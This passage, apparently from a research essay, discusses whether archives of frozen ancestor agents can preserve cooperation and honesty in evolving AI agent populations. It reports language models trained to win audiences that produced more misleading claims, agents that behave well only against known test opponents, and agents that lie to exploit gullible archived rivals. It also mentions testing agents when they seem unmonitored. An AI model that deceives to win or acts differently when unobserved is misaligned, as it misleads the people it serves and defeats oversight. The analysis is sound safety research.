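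In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) simulated finite populations with random mutation and found that they cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. But the populations can spend much longer at some stages than at others, and under some conditions they play tit-for-tat almost all the time. So a population can cooperate for long periods without an archive, even though it never becomes permanently safe from defectors.

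Suppose a share e of every agent's matches is against frozen defectors, perhaps saved during an earlier period of defection. Tit-for-tat gets 9 points in each of those matches and unconditional cooperators get none. This gives tit-for-tat an average advantage of 9e points per match, even when no live agent defects.

If e is one tenth, tit-for-tat averages 27.9 points and unconditional cooperation averages 27. If agents are copied in proportion to their scores, the ratio of tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators grows by 3.3 per cent per generation, so an even split becomes about 96 to 4 after 100 generations.

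Tit-for-tat's advantage over unconditional cooperators has to outweigh copying errors. If 1 per cent of tit-for-tat's copies lose the ability to retaliate in each generation, unconditional cooperators level off at about 31 per cent of the population. If 2 per cent do, they reach 62 per cent, and defectors can invade. The frozen defectors help by keeping the share of unconditional cooperators below the threshold for an invasion, though they also lower that threshold slightly, from 44 to 43 per cent, because a live defector gets one more point against them than tit-for-tat does.

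The advantage must also exceed any payoff lost by using a retaliatory strategy. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that tit-for-tat must track the other player's moves and can get stuck in a feud after a mistake. In their model of an infinitely large population without mutation, even a small loss of this kind means that defectors eventually take over. In the ten-round game, frozen defectors preserve retaliation only if the loss per match is below 9e, or 0.9 points when e is one tenth. The same limit applies if customers prefer agents that never retaliate.

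Fixing each match at ten rounds is also a convenient simplification. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that players who know when the game will end have a reason to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. An agent that plays tit-for-tat but always defects in round ten gets 32 points against tit-for-tat. It gets 9 against a frozen defector, the same as tit-for-tat does, so the archive gives no protection against it. If each match instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, it still lasts ten rounds on average and the expected scores in the table stay the same, but no agent can plan for the last round.

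García and van Veelen show more generally that no strategy in the repeated game is permanently safe. For any equilibrium, some harmless-looking variant can spread by chance and allow an invader to succeed that could not have done so without it. Frozen unconditional defectors block only one of these routes to invasion.

One of those routes involves the archive itself. An agent that recognised the frozen defectors, retaliated against them and cooperated unconditionally with everyone else would score the same as tit-for-tat as long as no live agent defected. Selection would not favour either, and a new defector could exploit the agent that retaliates only against the frozen ones. KataGo similarly learned to resist the past attackers it trained against but still lost to new ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests testing agents when they appear to be unmonitored, which would make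 such narrow good behaviour easier to detect.

### Choosing partners may work better

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) contains the closest published test of frozen defectors. Each of the 10,000 simulated individuals could give up one point to give another individual two, and could base the decision on whether the other had helped someone the last time it had the chance. With random pairing, cooperation rose and fell in cycles and averaged 52 per cent.

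Roberts then prevented a tenth of the individuals in each generation from cooperating, regardless of their strategy. This steadied the cycles and raised the average level of cooperation. The forced defectors gave discriminating strategies an advantage over those that helped everyone, as the frozen defectors do in the calculation. But the forced defectors weren't ancestors, and they still passed on their own strategies.

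Letting individuals look for a partner with a good reputation worked much better, raising cooperation to 96 per cent without any forced defectors. When Roberts combined partner choice with forced defectors, cooperation fell to 81 per cent, partly because a tenth of the population could not cooperate. If customers and agents can see reliable records and refuse to deal with cheats, an archive of cheats may therefore do more harm than it prevents.

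However, once individuals chose their partners well, it no longer mattered how they would have treated a cheat, and this part of their strategy drifted. If reputations later became unreliable, the population might no longer have had this second defence against cheats. Occasional test matches against frozen cheats, with no choice of partner, could preserve it, although Roberts didn't test this.

### When dishonesty wins the match

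Retaliation is unusually easy to preserve because it earns points against the agents it protects against, whereas honesty may lose points. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Another language model played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who each picked the message they preferred from a pair.

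The researchers tested two training methods. The table covers the method that trained the models both to imitate winning messages and to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
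| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model won more often and misled more often. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. In four of the other five cases, the rate of misleading messages rose by about 1.5 percentage points or less, and the results don't prove that the false claims won over the audience. But the competition didn't reward accuracy, because the simulated audience judged the messages without the original product description, biography or article. Instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent the increase in false claims.

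The advantage in sales also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These results apply to the archive proposal because the untrained model is a frozen ancestor, and each trained model beat its ancestor. Copying whichever agent did best against its ancestors would therefore have favoured the less honest model in five of six cases. Adding more ancestors wouldn't help if the same audience judged the matches.

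The ancestors' own faults could make the problem worse. Suppose an archive of negotiating agents contains early versions that accepted any claim about a rival offer. A new agent that invents rival offers will do well against them, so those matches reward lying. If live agents have since learned to check such claims, the archive may keep rewarding lying after it has stopped working elsewhere. The same thing happens in the rock-paper-scissors result, where a large enough group of players with a fixed weakness leads the population to specialise in exploiting it.

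One solution is to score the matches differently, for example by giving a judge the facts and deducting points for false claims, so that honesty helps an agent win. But the same judge could assess agents without any ancestors present, so the archive would be useful only if old opponents tempted or tricked agents in ways that current ones don't.

An ancestral snapshot can also serve as an anchor, with training penalising the new agent for moving away from the ancestor's behaviour. This can preserve honesty even when being honest makes the agent lose matches. It also preserves the ancestor's mistakes and may hold back improvements. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced harmful behaviour but also made models perform worse.

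### Old tests and untested populations

An archive that works as a test when a developer creates it can later become useless. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* defines its evolving population over a period in which the models' tasks stay roughly the same. Over longer periods, new tools, laws and kinds of fraud change what good behaviour requires. Archived fraudster agents would keep rewarding defences against old scams, even if those defences now mostly blocked honest customers. Once every new agent beats all the archived ones, the scores no longer favour any new agent over another, a problem called disengagement.

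A developer could keep adding new opponents and retire those that no longer resemble anything an agent is likely to meet. But this removes the protection against the retired opponents returning. As a compromise, the developer could occasionally test agents against the retired opponents without letting the results affect which agents are copied, and count those results in selection again if agents began to fail.

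The evidence that archives can reduce forgetting and cycling comes from training runs such as AlphaStar's and Kumar and colleagues', where one system controlled the matches, the scores and the copying. Simulations of language-model populations show that selection can change a population's behaviour, sometimes for the worse, but none of the studies described here tested whether frozen ancestors could prevent the change. Applying the training results to agents in real use is therefore an inference, and its weakest step is the assumption that the desired trait helps an agent win.

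The simulated market would be an easy place to start testing this. Researchers could run three versions of the same market: one with frozen agents from earlier generations, one with an equal number of newly written opponents, and one with neither. Comparing the first two would show whether ancestors have any special value or whether any extra variety would work as well. To find out whether a trait had really lasted, they would then need to test the final agents against opponents that had never been in the archive.
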